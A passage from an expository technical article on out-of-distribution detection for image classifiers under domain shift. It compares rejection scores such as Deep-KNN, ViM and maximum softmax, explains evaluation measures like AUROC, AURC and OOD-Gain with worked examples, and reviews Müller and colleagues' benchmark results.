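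None of the nine formulas separates a change of style from a change of class. To see the consequences, imagine three features that respond to legs, fur texture and rounded ears, and a training photo of a dog with the values (3, 4, 0). In a cartoon with flat colours the fur texture disappears. Deep-KNN then gives these distances to the dog photo:

| Image | Features | Distance | Wanted behaviour |
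|---|---|---|---|
| photo of a bear | (3, 4, 4) | 0.66 | reject |
| cartoon of a dog | (3, 0, 0) | 0.89 | classify |
| cartoon of a bear | (3, 0, 4) | 1.13 | reject |

Among the cartoons, the bear is further away than the dog, as it should be. But any threshold low enough to reject the photo of the bear also rejects the cartoon dog. Scores based on the logits have the same problem. If fur texture counts towards "dog", its absence from the cartoon lowers the dog logit and raises the energy, as would happen with an image from an unseen class that matches "dog" poorly.

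Training on several source domains should help somewhat. If they include sketches, which also lack fur texture, Deep-KNN may find a sketched dog close to the cartoon one. The Mahalanobis score will also give less weight to differences in fur texture, because texture already varies a lot within the class. Neither effect helps with variation missing from the source domains. In tests by Müller and colleagues, ViM and Deep-KNN filtered out many wrong answers in the target domains, but also many correct ones.

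A more recent score provides figures on this. Mondal, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, extend a method that they first published in 2025. Like ReAct, it reshapes each feature before computing the energy, but they derive the shape from an explicit goal. For a feature h, they look for a reshaped feature h′ that minimizes

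L = −D + α[I(h; h′) − β I(h′; y)].

D measures how far apart the values of h′ are for familiar and unfamiliar images. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and y indicates whether an image is familiar. The constants α and β weight the terms (this α is unrelated to the one in ViM). The best h′ separates the two groups while discarding whatever else h contained.

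The best shape depends on the distribution assumed for the features of unfamiliar images. If it is a bell curve and α is large, the best shape flattens high values, much as ReAct does. If extreme values are more common, it also sets small values to zero. Since the true distribution is unknown, Mondal and colleagues use a curve of three straight segments with seven adjustable numbers, which can approximate all of these shapes.

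The test used a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet-1K. Each figure below is the percentage chance that a random test image gets a higher rejection score than a random ordinary one, so 50 is no better than guessing. The unseen classes come from two difficult datasets, including NINCO. The new styles come from ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and similar images of known classes.

| Score | Difficult unseen classes | Known classes in new styles | Average over eight covariate shifts |
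|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax | 76.02 | 80.51 | 67.99 |
| Energy | 75.89 | 87.03 | 69.04 |
| Energy with ReAct | 77.38 | 85.98 | 69.08 |
| Deep-KNN | 71.10 | 87.64 | 68.09 |
| ViM | 72.08 | 87.94 | 69.79 |
| Three-segment curve | 78.15 | 86.27 | 71.23 |

The eight covariate shifts include corrupted, adversarial and computer-generated images as well as new styles, and the new method's average was the second best of 21. Mondal and colleagues count this as a success because a network may be unreliable on such images and users should know. For domain generalization, it is more of a concern. Every score in the table separates new styles from ordinary images better than it separates the difficult unseen classes from them, although easier unseen classes gave values between about 85 and 96. Some flags on ImageNet-R would be justified, since the network surely misclassifies part of it, but the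 scores would also flag images that the network classifies correctly.

The new method also needs more data than the others. Mondal and colleagues tuned its seven numbers on familiar images and 1,763 images of unseen classes from OpenImage-O, whereas Müller and colleagues used no images of unseen classes before the test.

### Setting the threshold

Under the 95% rule of Müller and colleagues, a researcher with 1,000 source-domain validation images sorts their scores from low to high and puts the threshold just above the 950th. The system then accepts 950 of the images and rejects the other 50, even though they also belong to known classes and familiar domains. These mistaken rejections are the tradeoff for being able to reject anything.

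The validation images must be different from the training images. With Deep-KNN and k = 1, every training image is its own nearest neighbour at a distance of zero. A threshold set on the training images would therefore be zero, and the system would reject practically every new image. Other scores have a milder form of this problem, because a network usually fits its training images better than new ones.

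The choice of 95% fixes the acceptance rate only for source-domain images. Coverage, the share of target images that the system accepts, depends on how far the new domain shifts the scores, which can't be measured without target images. With the same rule, Deep-KNN accepted 98% of the images from LabelMe, one of the VLCS domains, but only 14% of those from camera location 46 in TerraIncognita (medians over nine classifiers). Neither test contained unseen classes. High coverage doesn't necessarily mean high accuracy, as ERM did poorly on LabelMe in DomainBed.

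Müller and colleagues also tried a threshold based on accuracy. They used source-domain images to estimate the probability of a wrong answer at each score, requiring that this probability never fall as the score rises. They then accepted an image only if its estimated probability of error was no higher than the classifier's overall error rate on source-domain images, which would be 5% for a classifier with 95% accuracy on those images. Among source-domain images, the accepted answers should then be at least as accurate as the classifier's answers overall. In a new domain, the same score may correspond to a higher error rate, and the estimate cannot correct for that.

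## What counts as a correct rejection, and how is it measured?

Rejecting a cartoon of an apple is correct if apple is not a known class. It's harder to judge the rejection of a cartoon dog that the classifier would have labeled a horse. Dog is a known class, which is a reason to accept the image, but accepting it would output the wrong label.

Researchers pursue two different aims here. Under the class-based aim, a system should accept every image of a known class and reject every image of an unseen class. Under the error-based aim, it should reject whatever the classifier would get wrong. The classifier always gets unseen classes wrong, so the aims conflict only over misclassified images of known classes:

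| Image | Class-based aim | Error-based aim |
|---|---|---|
| known class, classified correctly | accept | accept |
| known class, misclassified | accept | reject |
| unseen class | reject | reject |

Suppose a classifier correctly labels 800 of the 1,000 known-class images in a target domain, and the test also includes 250 images of unseen classes. A rejection score accepts 620 of the 800 correctly classified images, 80 of the 200 misclassified images and 50 of the unseen-class images. By the class-based aim, the system handles 900 of the 1,250 images correctly, because it accepts 700 known-class images and rejects 200 unseen-class images. By the error-based aim, it handles 940 correctly, because it accepts 620 correctly classified images and rejects 120 misclassified images and 200 unseen-class images.

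Another score might accept 600 of the correctly classified images, 160 of the misclassified ones and, again, 50 of the unseen-class ones. It would make 960 correct decisions under the class-based aim but only 840 under the error-based aim. Which score looks better depends on the aim, even though both reject the same number of unseen-class images.

### The argument over misclassified images

Averly and Chao (2023), in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, argue for the error-based aim because it settles what to do with new domains. Some earlier researchers wanted to reject every image in an unfamiliar style, while others wanted to accept all those that showed known classes. Neither rule suits a classifier that gets only some of these images right. On ImageNet-R, which shows known classes in new styles, a standard ResNet-50 classified 36.2% of images correctly. The same architecture trained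 with CLIP, a method that learns from images paired with text, reached 60.6%. For both classifiers, rejecting every image would discard correct answers and accepting every image would let errors through. The images that should be rejected also differ between the two.

Even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs can miss some of a classifier's errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) simulated such a detector by using the true labels of their test images. They built 54 scenarios from three data sets of small images and two network architectures. In the 18 scenarios where the unfamiliar images came from unseen classes, the detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. The errors it missed were on images of known classes, which a perfect detector of unseen classes accepts by design.

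The gap can be far larger in domain generalization, where classifiers make more mistakes. In the example above, the classifier makes 450 errors, 200 on known classes and 250 on unseen ones, so a perfect detector of unseen classes would miss 44% of the errors. If the classifier had the baseline's 47.2% accuracy on TerraIncognita and 25% of the images came from unseen classes, the detector would miss about 61%.

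Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) object in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* that many papers on OOD detection give catching a classifier's failures as their goal, but then test whether a score can tell two data sets apart. Such a test rewards a score for accepting familiar images even when the classifier gets them wrong.

Later work on runtime monitors, which check a classifier's answers while it is in use, has adopted the error-based aim. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to choose thresholds, does so partly to avoid defining "out-of-distribution" (OOD). *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with vision-based landing, repeats Guérin and colleagues' point that OOD detection is at best a rough proxy for finding errors.

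When only the domain changes, "out-of-distribution" is hard to define, which is a good reason to prefer the error-based aim. Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10 photos in steps, and their classifier's accuracy fell from 93.7% to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%. No particular step marks where the photos become unfamiliar. The argument is weaker for unseen classes, as Guérin and colleagues concede, because the list of training classes defines them fairly well. Borderline cases remain, such as the picture of a bicycle that also shows its rider.

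The class-based aim makes more sense when finding a new class is valuable in itself. Chaudhari, Wald and Saria (2025), in *Open-Set Domain Adaptation Under Background Distribution Shift*, give the example of tissue slides from a new region that include a tumour type absent from training. Detecting the new type lets developers update the model or refer the cases to a person. A misclassified slide of a known tumour also needs attention, but the model then needs better training on an existing class rather than a new label. If a system rejects both kinds of slide without distinguishing them, someone still has to identify those that show a new type.

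The error-based aim can also hide a failure to detect unseen classes. In the TerraIncognita calculation, a score that rejected every misclassified animal from the known classes but accepted every image of the unseen ones (elephant, giraffe and horse) would still catch 61% of all errors. An open-world extension is meant to reveal this failure, so it needs more than a single error-based figure.

The set of errors changes with the classifier. Jaeger and colleagues point out that a method that makes a classifier less accurate may add errors that are easy to detect, and so improve its apparent ability to detect errors. This matters when researchers compare classifiers, as Müller and colleagues also did, but not when they compare post-hoc scores on one fixed classifier. The class-based aim avoids the problem because an apple is an unseen class for every PACS classifier.

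For tests with unseen classes, Jaeger and colleagues propose the compromise of leaving misclassified known-class images out of the evaluation. In the example, this removes the 200 disputed images and leaves 800 correctly classified images and 250 from unseen classes. The test then focuses on how well the score separates unseen classes from images the classifier gets right. Averly and Chao instead keep all the images but report results separately for misclassified known-class images and for unseen classes. This means reporting more numbers, but readers can then judge the results by whichever aim suits their purpose.

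The aim can even affect how to build a score. Many scores use the training images as examples of acceptable inputs, but the classifier may misclassify some of them. Guérin and colleagues removed the misclassified images before fitting a monitor called Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the features of each class and rejects anything outside them. The average share of errors it caught rose from 75% to 77%, and the share of its rejections that were justified stayed at 68%. The gain was small but statistically clear. They didn't try the same step with nearest-neighbour scores, which a single odd training image can distort.

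### Measures for each aim

The table below lists the common measures. In the first five rows, "known" means images of known classes, and the test designer still has to choose their domain.

| Measure | What it computes | Aim |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | chance that a random unseen-class image has a higher rejection score than a random known one | class-based |
| Failure AUROC | chance that a random misclassified image has a higher rejection score than a random correctly classified one | error-based |
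| False-positive rate at 95% acceptance | share of unseen-class images accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of known ones | class-based |
| H-score | harmonic mean of the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly and the share of unseen-class images it rejects | both in part |
| OSCR | share of known images accepted and classified correctly, plotted against the share of unseen-class images accepted | both in part |
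| Risk-coverage curve | error rate among accepted images, plotted against the share accepted | error-based |
| OOD-Gain | accuracy on accepted target images minus accuracy on all target images | error-based |
| ID-Gain | accuracy on accepted target images minus accuracy on source-domain test images | error-based |
| Coverage | share of target images accepted | neither on its own |

**AUROC** stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". The curve plots the share of unseen-class images rejected against the share of known-class images wrongly rejected, and the area under it equals the chance given in the table. If three known-class images have rejection scores of 1, 2 and 5 and two unseen-class images have scores of 4 and 6, the unseen-class image scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 83%. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it measures how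 well a score ranks images but not which images a system using that score would accept.

**The false-positive rate at 95% acceptance** describes one point on the same curve. A false positive here is an unseen-class image that the system wrongly accepts. Chaudhari and colleagues use the term for the opposite error, a source-domain image that the system wrongly flags as new, so it's worth checking the definition before comparing papers.

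Averly and Chao set the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified source images, rather than the usual 95% of all source images. Correctly classified images tend to get higher confidence scores, so this threshold can be stricter. With a ResNet-50 and eight data sets of unseen classes, it accepted fewer unseen-class images on average for all five scores, and maximum softmax improved the most. It also rejects more source images, but Averly and Chao report that most of the extra ones are misclassified.

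**The H-score** is common in research on domain adaptation with unseen classes. If k is the share of known images that the system accepts and classifies correctly, and q is the share of unseen-class images it rejects, then

H = 2kq / (k + q).

In the example, k is 62% and q is 80%, so H is 69.9%. A harmonic mean is close to the smaller of its two parts, so a system that accepts nearly every unseen-class image gets a low H even if it is accurate on known classes. H also doesn't depend on how many unseen-class images the test contains, as long as the two rates stay the same.

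The open-set classification rate (**OSCR**), which Dhamija and colleagues proposed in 2018, tracks these two quantities over all thresholds. In the example, the curve passes through the point where the system accepts 20% of unseen-class images and correctly answers 62% of known ones. At the loosest threshold, the system accepts every image and the curve ends at 100% and 80%. The area under the curve therefore can't exceed the classifier's accuracy. Both OSCR and the H-score count a misclassified known image as a failure even if the system rejects it.

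**The risk-coverage curve** comes from selective classification, the study of classifiers that may decline to answer. Risk is usually the error rate among accepted images. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) notes that rejecting more images lowers both risk and coverage, so the two figures should be read together. Without unseen classes, the example has a risk of 11.4% (80 errors among 700 accepted images) at 70% coverage and 20% at full coverage. The area under the curve, AURC, averages the risk over all coverages, and lower is better.

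Jaeger and colleagues recommended AURC as the main measure because it reflects both the accuracy of the classifier and the quality of the score. In their tests, the best score depended on the source of the errors. With a vision transformer, maximum softmax did better than the Mahalanobis score on shifted camera-trap images of known animals, with an AURC of 7.1% against 17.0%. Mahalanobis did better on a set of house numbers when they left some digits out of training, with 12.4% against 14.7%. Averly and Chao also found that maximum softmax was generally best at separating correct from incorrect answers on known classes, but they found no clear winner on unseen ones.

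Three of the four people who made that recommendation helped write a critique of AURC two years later. In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) consider the error rate among accepted images a valid measure at one chosen threshold. A patient can use it, for instance, to learn how likely an accepted diagnosis is to be wrong. They object to averaging it over all thresholds because this gives too much weight to mistakes made with high confidence.

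Moving a single mistake by one rank can sharply change the average risk, where risk is the share of accepted images that are misclassified. Suppose a classifier makes one mistake on five images, which are accepted one at a time from the most to the least trusted. If the mistake comes first, the risks are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, which average 0.457. If it comes second, the average is 0.257. Traub and colleagues propose using the generalized risk instead, which divides the number of accepted errors by the number of all images. The area under its curve is the AUGRC.

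| Position of the mistake | AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.457 | 0.200 |
| 2nd | 0.257 | 0.160 |
| 3rd | 0.157 | 0.120 |
| 4th | 0.090 | 0.080 |
| 5th | 0.040 | 0.040 |

Moving the mistake down one place always improves AUGRC by 0.04, but it improves AURC by 0.20 at the top of the list and by 0.05 at the bottom. In tests with 13 confidence scores, switching from AURC to AUGRC substantially changed the rankings on five of six data sets. Traub and colleagues also criticize failure AUROC because it ignores how many mistakes the classifier makes. A poor classifier with easily recognized mistakes can get a better failure AUROC than a good one whose few mistakes are hard to spot.

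### What the study's three measures show

Müller and colleagues summarize each result by OOD-Gain, ID-Gain and Coverage at their 95% threshold. OOD-Gain is the difference in risk between full coverage and the coverage at that threshold on the risk-coverage curve. OOD-Gain uses only one threshold, so the objection to averaging doesn't apply to it.

These measures fit the study's goal of accepting images from a new domain whenever the classifier can handle them. Müller and colleagues call a score admissible if accuracy among the accepted images falls steadily as the threshold loosens. They define admissibility only for mild covariate shifts. The open-world extension uses the same measures for a class-based question, which changes their meaning.

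Without the 250 unseen-class images, the accuracy is 80% on all images and 620/700, or 88.6%, on accepted ones, so OOD-Gain is 8.6 percentage points. Müller and colleagues don't say how accepted images of unseen classes affect the accuracy, but they must count as errors. Including all 250 lowers the accuracy before rejection to 800/1,250, or 64%. The accuracy after rejection depends on how many of them the score accepts. The table assumes a source-domain accuracy of 95% for ID-Gain.

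| | No unseen classes | 20% of unseen accepted | 50% accepted | 70% accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on accepted images | 88.6% | 82.7% | 75.2% | 70.9% |
| OOD-Gain (points) | 8.6 | 18.7 | 11.2 | 6.9 |
| ID-Gain (points) | −6.4 | −12.3 | −19.8 | −24.1 |
| Coverage | 70% | 60% | 66% | 70% |
| Generalized risk | 8.0% | 10.4% | 16.4% | 20.4% |
| H-score | – | 69.9% | 55.4% | 40.4% |

Adding unseen classes to the test raises OOD-Gain from 8.6 to 11.2 points for a score that accepts half of the unseen-class images, even though accuracy on the accepted images falls from 88.6% to 75.2%. OOD-Gain rises because accuracy without rejection falls even further. ID-Gain reflects the drop in accepted accuracy because its baseline is accuracy on source images, which doesn't change when unseen classes are added.

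Coverage is also harder to interpret on the extended test. Müller and colleagues mark higher coverage as better, while warning that it isn't informative alone. But the score that detects unseen classes best has the lowest coverage there, because it rejects more of the images from those classes.

### When does OOD-Gain rise?

Let A be the classifier's accuracy on known-class images of the target domain, c the share of them that the score accepts, and a the accuracy among those accepted. Let u be the share of unseen-class images accepted, and r the number of unseen-class images added per known one. For each known image, the test then contains 1 + r images, of which the classifier gets A right. The system accepts c + ur of them and answers ca correctly. OOD-Gain is therefore

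G(r) = ca / (c + ur) − A / (1 + r).

Without unseen classes, r is 0 and the gain is a − A. To see what happens when the first few are added, take the derivative at r = 0:

G′(0) = A − au/c.

The derivative is positive, and the gain rises, whenever

u < cA / a.

In the example, cA/a is 0.70 × 0.80 / 0.886, or about 63%. The score accepts 70% of known-class images, so accepting slightly fewer of the unseen-class ones is enough to make the gain rise. With u at 60%, a share of 20% unseen classes brings the gain to 8.9 points, up from 8.6, although the score hardly distinguishes unseen classes from known ones. (The limit tightens a little as the share grows. At 20%, u has to be below about 62% for the gain to exceed its starting value.)

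OOD-Gain can also rise when the score has no special ability to detect new classes. The score in the example accepts 80 of the 200 misclassified known images, or 40%. If it accepted images from unseen classes at the same rate, OOD-Gain would rise to 13.5 points. That is still useful under the error-based aim, because the added images are all errors and the score rejects 60% of them.

The limit differs between scores, which makes them harder to compare. Suppose a classifier is 50% accurate on known classes. If a strict score accepts 40% of known images and the classifier is 80% accurate on those, the gain rises only when u is below 25%. If a lenient score accepts 85% and the classifier is 55% accurate on those, the gain rises whenever u is below 77%. Both curves could therefore slope upwards even though the scores accept very different shares of images from unseen classes.

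OOD-Gain still partly measures detection. With A, a, c and the share of unseen classes fixed, the gain always rises as the score accepts fewer unseen-class images. A random score has zero gain at every share because it accepts known and unseen-class images at the same rate and doesn't improve accuracy. But the gain also depends on how well the score filters ordinary mistakes and how many images it rejects overall. Reporting c and u alongside the gain would let readers separate these effects.

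### Which known images should serve as the reference?

AUROC and the false-positive rate compare unseen-class images with known-class ones, but an open-world extension has known-class images from both the source domains and the target domain. If the source domains are photos, paintings and sketches and the target domain is cartoons, a designer can compare a cartoon of an unseen class, such as apple, with either a photo of a dog or a cartoon dog.

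Comparing target-domain images of unseen classes with source images changes both the domain and the class. Suppose a score gives every source image a 1 and every cartoon a 2, whatever the image shows. Its AUROC for cartoons of unseen classes is 100% against source images but 50% against cartoons of known classes, with ties counted as half, which is no better than guessing. Only the comparison within the target domain shows that the score responds to style alone, because it holds the domain roughly fixed. Some difference remains because the added images come from another data set.

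In an appendix, Müller and colleagues calculate the AUROC between source images and each of three groups from the target test: correctly classified images, misclassified images and images of unseen classes. They consider a score ideal if it reaches 100% for the misclassified images and at most 50% for the correctly classified ones. These comparisons show whether a score flags everything in the new domain, because the AUROC is then high for both the correctly classified and the unseen-class images. But they can't replace a direct comparison between known and unseen classes in the target domain. If every target image scores above every source image, both AUROCs are 100%, however the score ranks the unseen classes against the known ones.

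Designers still need source images to choose the threshold. If the threshold in the example accepts 95% of source images, its false-positive rate at 95% acceptance is 20%, the share of unseen-class images it lets through. But the same threshold accepts only 70% of the known images in the target domain. Accepting 95% of those would require a looser threshold, which could let through far more than 20% of the unseen-class images. The rate measured with the source-based threshold describes what a deployed system would accept. Setting the threshold on target images instead measures how well the score separates unseen classes from known ones in the new domain.

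Domain generalization allows evaluation on target images, since their labels are used only to measure a finished system. This evaluation matters most when the known classes have shifted a long way, because existing detectors of new classes get worse under such a shift, as Chaudhari and colleagues note. A false-positive rate as they define it, measured on source images, would not fully reflect this decline. In the example, that rate is only 5%, but the system wrongly flags 30% of known-class images in the target domain.

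## What did the experiments on the extended benchmarks find?

In the 2023 study by Müller and colleagues, ViM and Deep-KNN, two rejection scores that compare an image's features with those of the training images, performed best on unseen classes. On PACS and TerraIncognita, they also rejected more images of known classes than the other scores did, including many that the classifier had labelled correctly. It is therefore hard to tell how much of their lead comes from detecting new classes and how much from rejecting more images overall.

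### The set-up

In their study, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, Müller and colleagues used the four benchmarks as well as DomainNet and SVIRO, a set of car-interior images whose ten domains are ten car models. Leaving out one domain at a time gives 32 tasks, with 16 from the four benchmarks, six from DomainNet and ten from SVIRO.

For each task they trained nine classifiers. Three of them used ERM, the ordinary training method, with different network architectures: a ResNet, a Vision Transformer and a Swin Transformer. The other six used methods meant to make a classifier more robust:

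- GroupDRO gives more weight to the source domains where the classifier does worst.
- VREx penalizes differences in error between source domains.
- Fish favours training steps that help in several domains at once.
- SagNet discourages the network from relying on style.
- Mixup trains on blends of two images.
- SD (spectral decoupling) penalizes large logits.

That makes 288 trained networks, one for each pairing of a task and a classifier. Applying nine rejection scores to each network gives 2,592 combinations. Müller and colleagues used the settings suggested in DomainBed, or settings known to work for the two transformers, and kept the version of each network that was most accurate on source-domain validation images. Because they trained only one network per pairing, the study can't show how much retraining would change a result.

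Only the 16 tasks from the four benchmarks have an open-world extension. For these tasks, the share of unseen classes rose from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points.

### Results without unseen classes

In one example from PACS, Müller trained an ERM classifier on art, photos and sketches, then sorted the cartoons by their Deep-KNN score. The classifier was right on all nine of the lowest-scoring cartoons he printed, but on only two of the nine highest-scoring ones. Across the larger experiment, accuracy mostly fell as the threshold loosened, which Müller requires of a useful score.

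The next table gives the median OOD-Gain (the rise in accuracy from rejection) in percentage points, followed by the median coverage, both at the 95% threshold. Energy, with or without ReAct, was within one point of the maximum logit score on both measures.

| Score | PACS | VLCS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet | SVIRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-KNN | 11 at 66% | 2 at 87% | 8 at 82% | 32 at 37% | 4 at 85% | 4 at 28% |
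| ViM | 9 at 66% | 2 at 85% | 5 at 87% | 28 at 41% | 2 at 90% | 4 at 19% |
| Maximum softmax | 7 at 84% | 2 at 93% | 8 at 84% | 4 at 85% | 3 at 94% | 4 at 60% |
| Maximum logit | 9 at 80% | 2 at 92% | 9 at 81% | 5 at 85% | 2 at 93% | 2 at 67% |
| Mahalanobis | 1 at 80% | 0 at 93% | 1 at 91% | 5 at 62% | −1 at 92% | 2 at 20% |
| Gaussian mixture | 2 at 76% | 0 at 85% | 0 at 92% | 7 at 56% | −1 at 93% | 3 at 20% |
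| PCA reconstruction | 1 at 78% | 0 at 88% | 0 at 93% | 1 at 87% | −1 at 92% | 0 at 87% |

The last three scores did poorly almost everywhere. On DomainNet, their median gain was negative, so the classifier was slightly less accurate on the images accepted using these scores than on the whole target domain. Rejecting images at random would not have lowered accuracy on average.

The other scores differ greatly only on TerraIncognita. An example with 100 camera-trap images, assuming the 47% accuracy that ERM reached in DomainBed, shows what its figures mean in practice. The counts are approximate because medians of separate quantities don't combine exactly.

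| | Correct answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep-KNN | 29 | 18 | 8 | 45 |
| Maximum softmax | 43 | 4 | 42 | 11 |

Deep-KNN rejects most of the errors, but it also rejects more than a third of the correct answers. Maximum softmax accepts nearly all the correct answers, but also most of the errors. Deep-KNN makes 74 right decisions under the error-based aim, and maximum softmax makes 54. Under the class-based aim, a system should accept all of these images, so Deep-KNN makes only 37 right decisions and maximum softmax makes 85.

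The drawback of a strict score is clearer on SVIRO. The classifiers were typically only about four points less accurate in a new car than in familiar ones, yet Deep-KNN rejected 72% of the images. Maximum softmax rejected 40% and achieved the same median gain.

The results also varied widely across target domains and classifiers. On TerraIncognita, Deep-KNN's gain ranged from 12 to 51 points and its coverage from 13% to 52%, while maximum softmax gained between 1 and 12 points at 68% to 96% coverage. On PACS, the gains ranged from 1 to 18 points for Deep-KNN and from 1 to 14 for maximum softmax. These ranges run from the 5th to the 95th percentile. Müller labels them confidence intervals in his thesis, but they describe how much the results differ from case to case and give little indication of how precisely the study measured the median.

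In most cases, rejection did not bring accuracy back to its source-domain level. On PACS, the median accuracy among images accepted by Deep-KNN or ViM matched accuracy on source-domain test images. On TerraIncognita, it was 8 points lower with Deep-KNN and 38 points lower with maximum softmax. On OfficeHome, the gap was at least 12 points with every score.

### Two domains where the threshold went wrong

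The most extreme case among the four benchmarks was camera location 46 in TerraIncognita, where Deep-KNN accepted only 14% of the known-class images and ViM accepted 13%. The accepted answers were much better than average, with median gains of 42 and 45 points respectively. But with Deep-KNN, a biologist with 1,000 known-class pictures from that camera would still have to sort about 860 by hand. Deep-KNN's gain was also unreliable, ranging from 2 to 54 points depending on the classifier.

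On LabelMe, by contrast, the scores rejected too few images. Deep-KNN accepted 98% of them with no gain in accuracy, although accuracy on the accepted images was 27 points below accuracy on source-domain images. ViM had the same medians. The logit-based scores did hardly better, with maximum softmax accepting 94% and raising accuracy by one point. Evidently the classifiers made many mistakes on images that all of these scores rated as familiar. A score can filter out mistakes only if it rates the misclassified images as less familiar than the correctly classified ones.

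### How much of the difference comes from the threshold?

On TerraIncognita, Deep-KNN and ViM have much better figures at the 95% threshold than maximum softmax, though they may not rank images any better. If a strict score and a lenient one rank images equally well, the developer could get the same result from either by moving the threshold.

Müller and colleagues compared ViM, maximum logit and the Gaussian mixture by plotting accuracy against coverage at every threshold. Averaged over the classifiers, maximum logit was slightly better than ViM on PACS, and neither was clearly ahead on TerraIncognita. The Gaussian mixture was worse than both. They conclude that ViM and maximum logit offer a similar trade-off between accuracy and coverage. ViM's accepted answers are more accurate at the 95% threshold because ViM rejects more images there.

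In the TerraIncognita column, the gap between 28 points for ViM and 5 for maximum logit therefore mostly reflects where the 95% rule puts the threshold on each score. It doesn't show that ViM is five or six times better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The gap still matters to a developer, who has no target images and can't draw these curves before deployment. With the 95% rule, ViM, unlike maximum logit, errs on the side of caution when the domain changes a lot.

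For the closed-set tests only, Müller also plots results for thresholds that accept 90% and 99% of source images, and reports that the scores compare in much the same way at acceptance rates near 95%.

The alternative threshold, based on the estimated probability of error, put more weight on accuracy. With ViM, accepted answers were in most cases at least as accurate as answers on source images, but coverage was low. Maximum logit gave higher coverage, but its accepted answers were often less accurate than answers on source images, notably on TerraIncognita. Müller and colleagues regard the threshold as tentative because it failed badly in a few domains even with ViM.

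### Results with unseen classes

When Müller and colleagues added unseen classes, OOD-Gain rose more for ViM and Deep-KNN than for maximum softmax and maximum logit, as shown in box plots of the gain at each of the six shares. They interpret this to mean that the logit-based scores are worse at rejecting images of unseen classes.

To test whether the pattern holds across classifiers, they fitted a hierarchical linear regression. An ordinary linear regression predicts a quantity, here OOD-Gain, as a sum of contributions from several factors. The hierarchical version also allows for groups of results that tend to be high or low together, such as all the results from one camera location. In simplified form, with p as the share of unseen classes, the model for rejection score k is

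gain = b + m·p + sₖ + tₖ·p + classifier terms + data set + target domain + error.

The number m measures how fast the gain generally rises with the share of unseen classes, and sₖ measures how much higher the gain is for score k than for the reference score at every share. The interaction tₖ measures how much faster the gain rises for score k than for the reference score. If tₖ were 0.2, the gain for score k would rise by five points more than the gain for the reference score between a share of 0% and a share of 25%. The classifier terms measure the same kinds of differences between the nine classifiers, including their interactions with the share and the score.

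The regression gave four results:

- The gain rose significantly with the share of unseen classes.
- ViM and Deep-KNN had significantly higher gains overall.
- The only significant interaction was ViM's with the share. Deep-KNN showed the same trend, but its results varied too much for it to reach significance.
- No effect involving the classifier was significant.

Only the third result is direct evidence about unseen classes. ViM and Deep-KNN already have higher gains on TerraIncognita when the test contains no unseen classes, so we would expect their overall gains to be higher there too. The general rise in gain with the share of unseen classes is also weak evidence, since OOD-Gain can rise even for a score with no special ability to detect them.

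ViM's interaction is stronger evidence, because a strict score's gain rises only if the score rejects most unseen-class images. With the TerraIncognita medians and the 47% accuracy assumed earlier, ViM's gain rises only if it accepts fewer than 26% of these images, compared with 78% for maximum softmax.

Even so, a steeper rise doesn't prove that ViM accepts unseen-class images at a different rate from misclassified images of known classes. Suppose each score accepted both at its rate for misclassified images, which is about 19% for ViM and 79% for maximum softmax on the same TerraIncognita figures. Raising the share of unseen classes to 25% would then lift ViM's gain from 28 to about 30 points and leave maximum softmax's gain at about 4. The slopes would differ only because ViM rejects more errors of every kind at this threshold.

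The open-world result supports choosing ViM over a logit-based score when the threshold follows the 95% rule, but it does not show whether ViM ranks unseen classes better. Testing that would require tightening the threshold on maximum logit until it accepted as few known-class target images as ViM does, then checking whether it still accepted more of the elephants and giraffes. For ordinary mistakes, the study's curves of accuracy against coverage allow this kind of comparison, and the two scores performed about equally. The study has no such curves for the extended tests.

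Müller and colleagues report neither the coefficients nor the p-values of the regression, so readers can judge the size of ViM's advantage only from the box plots. The regression may also overstate the certainty of the result. Each score has 864 values of OOD-Gain (16 domains, nine classifiers and six shares), but these come from only 144 trained networks, and the six values from each network are closely related. The regression accounts for differences between data sets and target domains, but it has no term for the individual network or for the photos that appear in several domains.

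### Which images do the scores flag?

AUROC avoids part of this problem because it does not depend on a threshold. For the extended tests with 25% unseen classes, Müller and colleagues compared source-domain images separately with correctly classified, misclassified and unseen-class images.

ViM and Deep-KNN gave high scores to many misclassified and unseen-class images, but also to many correctly classified ones. This agrees with the closed-set results on TerraIncognita and suggests that the two scores partly reflect the new domain itself.

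### Did training for robustness help?

Müller and colleagues found that the six methods designed for new domains brought no benefit for rejection. A benefit was plausible because, if a classifier has learned features that stay the same from photos to cartoons, a cartoon dog should lie close to the training dogs, and a feature-based score should be more likely to accept it. At the 95% threshold, however, none of these methods was consistently and significantly more accurate on accepted images than the ERM baseline. The regression on the extended tests, which included the two transformers, also showed no significant effect of the classifier.

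The most likely reason is that the methods didn't make the classifiers much more robust. Accuracy on all target images was similar for every classifier, apart from VREx on DomainNet, where training failed to converge with the chosen settings. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz had found much the same in DomainBed three years earlier. The study therefore provides little evidence about whether a method that did learn domain-independent features would improve rejection. It also tried only one group of settings per method, so better-tuned versions might work better.

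### How far the evidence reaches

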